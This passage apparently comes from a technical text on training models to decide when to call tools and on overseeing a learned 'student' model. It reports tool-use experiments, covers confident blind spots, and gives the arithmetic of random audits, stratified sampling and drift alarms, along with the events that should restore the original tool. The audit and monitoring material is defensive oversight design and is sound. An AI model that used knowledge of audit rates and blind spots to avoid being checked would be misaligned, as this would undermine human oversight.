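A model can also learn when to use a tool. In *Adapting While Learning* (2024), Lyu, Cao and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter language model scientific tools such as climate simulators and equation solvers. They trained it to write out correct solutions, based on the tools' results, without calling the tools. At the start of each pass through the data, they also checked which questions the model could already answer alone. The training target stayed a direct answer for those questions and became a sequence of tool calls for the rest. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

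| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without tools | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy when free to call tools | 56.2% | 66.1% |
| Questions on which it called a tool | 91% | 52% |
| Calls on questions it could answer alone | 89% | 41% |
| Calls on questions it could not | 91% | 68% |

After training, the model did slightly better without tools than the original model did when forced to use them (57.6%). The last row is less encouraging, because the trained model now answered without tools on about a third of the questions it was going to get wrong.

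How much this matters depends on whether the tool would have helped. On differential equations, the trained model failed 30 of 120 questions without tools, and it called a tool on only 14 of those. But when Lyu and colleagues forced it to use tools, it still failed 24 of the 30. Tools could therefore fix at most six of the failures, and letting the model choose when to use them gained a net four correct answers. It is probably better to train the model to call the tool on the questions the tool fixes than on every question it fails without tools.

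Later work finds that, by default, models are poor at deciding when to use a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on tasks built to range from trivial to impossible without a tool. One small model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced useful calls as well as useless ones. For one 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task.

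Sun and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activations, read just before it replied, to predict whether the model would fail without the tool. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96. It stayed above 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so the predictions reflected more than task difficulty. They used the prediction to write the first sentence of the reply, which stated whether the model would use a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. A team can adjust the classifier's threshold to trade accuracy for fewer calls, or the reverse.

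Training can reduce tool calls and improve accuracy at the same time. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter model trained to search selectively with a standard search-trained one on questions that the original model had answered correctly five times out of five. The selective model searched on 33.5% of these questions and answered 88.9% correctly, compared with 84.1% and 78.2% for the standard model. Needless calls can introduce errors as well as waste money. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that using a calculator on arithmetic word problems corrected 10 of one Llama model's wrong answers but made 219 of its right answers wrong.

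### When the student is confidently wrong

With τ = 0.80 in the example above, the student gives 15 wrong answers that the tool never checks. The system's records don't distinguish them from the 685 right ones. A higher threshold would send some of them to the tool, but the student gets five questions wrong even at a confidence above 0.95. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% when its circular group was about to die, so almost no confidence threshold would have triggered a call to the tool.

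Language models also sometimes fail to call a tool when they need one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) measured how often models could answer each question without tools over 1,024 attempts. On questions where the success rate was below 20%, some models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3, often did not call a tool. If a model misjudges what it knows, asking it whether it needs help won't reliably catch these cases.

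When engineers already know about a blind spot, they can write a rule that calls the tool in those cases, however confident the student is. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when their chess student's top five moves all looked winning, which is when the student was most confident. To find unknown blind spots, engineers have to run the tool on some cases that the student seems to have handled well.

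### Random audits

In a random audit, the team picks a share of the student's decisions by chance, runs the tool on them afterwards and compares the results. Suppose the student makes a million decisions and fails in 1 out of 10,000, and the team audits 1%. The chance that all 10,000 audits miss is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so the chance of catching at least one failure is about 63%. Auditing 3% raises it to 95%, which is the 3/n bound again. Around 100 failures occur in total and a 1% audit catches one of them on average, so auditing measures the failure rate and does little to prevent the harm. Decisions that nobody can reverse need a check before the student acts.

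The team should sample individual decisions rather than whole sessions. If all 100 failures happen in one long session, an audit of 1% of decisions has a 63% chance of finding at least one, while an audit of 1% of sessions has a 1% chance.

Auditing uncertain decisions more often makes better use of the tool, provided that every decision has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose the team audits 10% of 50,000 low-confidence decisions and 0.5% of the other 950,000, which is 9,750 audits. It finds ten failures in the first group and one in the second. Dividing each count by its audit rate gives

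10/0.10 + 1/0.005 = 100 + 200 = 300 failures

The estimate is imprecise because most of it depends on a single case. But a team that audited only the low-confidence decisions would have estimated the total at 100 and missed the larger group.

Counting rare failures is also a slow way to notice that a student is getting worse. If a month's audits catch one failure on average, they will catch four or more by chance in about 2% of months. An alarm set at four would go off 99% of the time if the failure rate rose tenfold, but only 14% of the time if it doubled. Ordinary disagreement with the tool gives an earlier signal because it is more frequent. If the student normally disagrees in 5% of 10,000 audits, a rise to 6% means 100 extra disagreements, which is more than four standard deviations. Average regret can serve the same purpose. Some arrangements also produce warnings without extra auditing,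 such as a rise in the number of plans that a safety check rejects.

Some audited cases should go to a different kind of tool or to a person, because the original tool can share the student's blind spots, as KataGo's search did.

### What should bring the tool back

Four events are good reasons to restore the tool, at least for the affected cases, until the student has passed new tests:

- The student meets new kinds of input. Gasse and colleagues saw performance drop on problems much larger than those in training. A student trained on medium-sized problems did well on them again, but that took new labels from strong branching.
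- Someone trains the student further, even for an unrelated purpose. The vision-language models that had absorbed some of their tools' work lost part of it as ordinary training went on, so earlier audits say little about the new version.
- The rules or the equipment change. If a quadcopter carries a heavier load, the simulation that checks its plans is wrong, and so is every label made with the old weight.
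- The audit error rises past a limit that the team fixed in advance.

All of this requires a tool that still runs. Hertneck and colleagues could not repeat their validation without the original MPC, because the test compares the network with it at every step. Labelling, training and validation originally took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. Keeping a label pipeline can take much less computation. For their largest problems, Bayramoğlu and colleagues gathered enough strong-branching scores by solving between 5 and 27 problems of each kind, whereas the graph network's training set took thousands.

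Regular audits also help here, because they keep the tool's code in use and somebody notices when it breaks. But a team that audits 1% of decisions would need about a hundred times the computing power its audits use to hand all decisions back to the tool, so it should decide beforehand which cases would go back first. It should also store a fixed set of inputs with the tool's old answers and rerun them after every software update, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the tool for a fault in the student.
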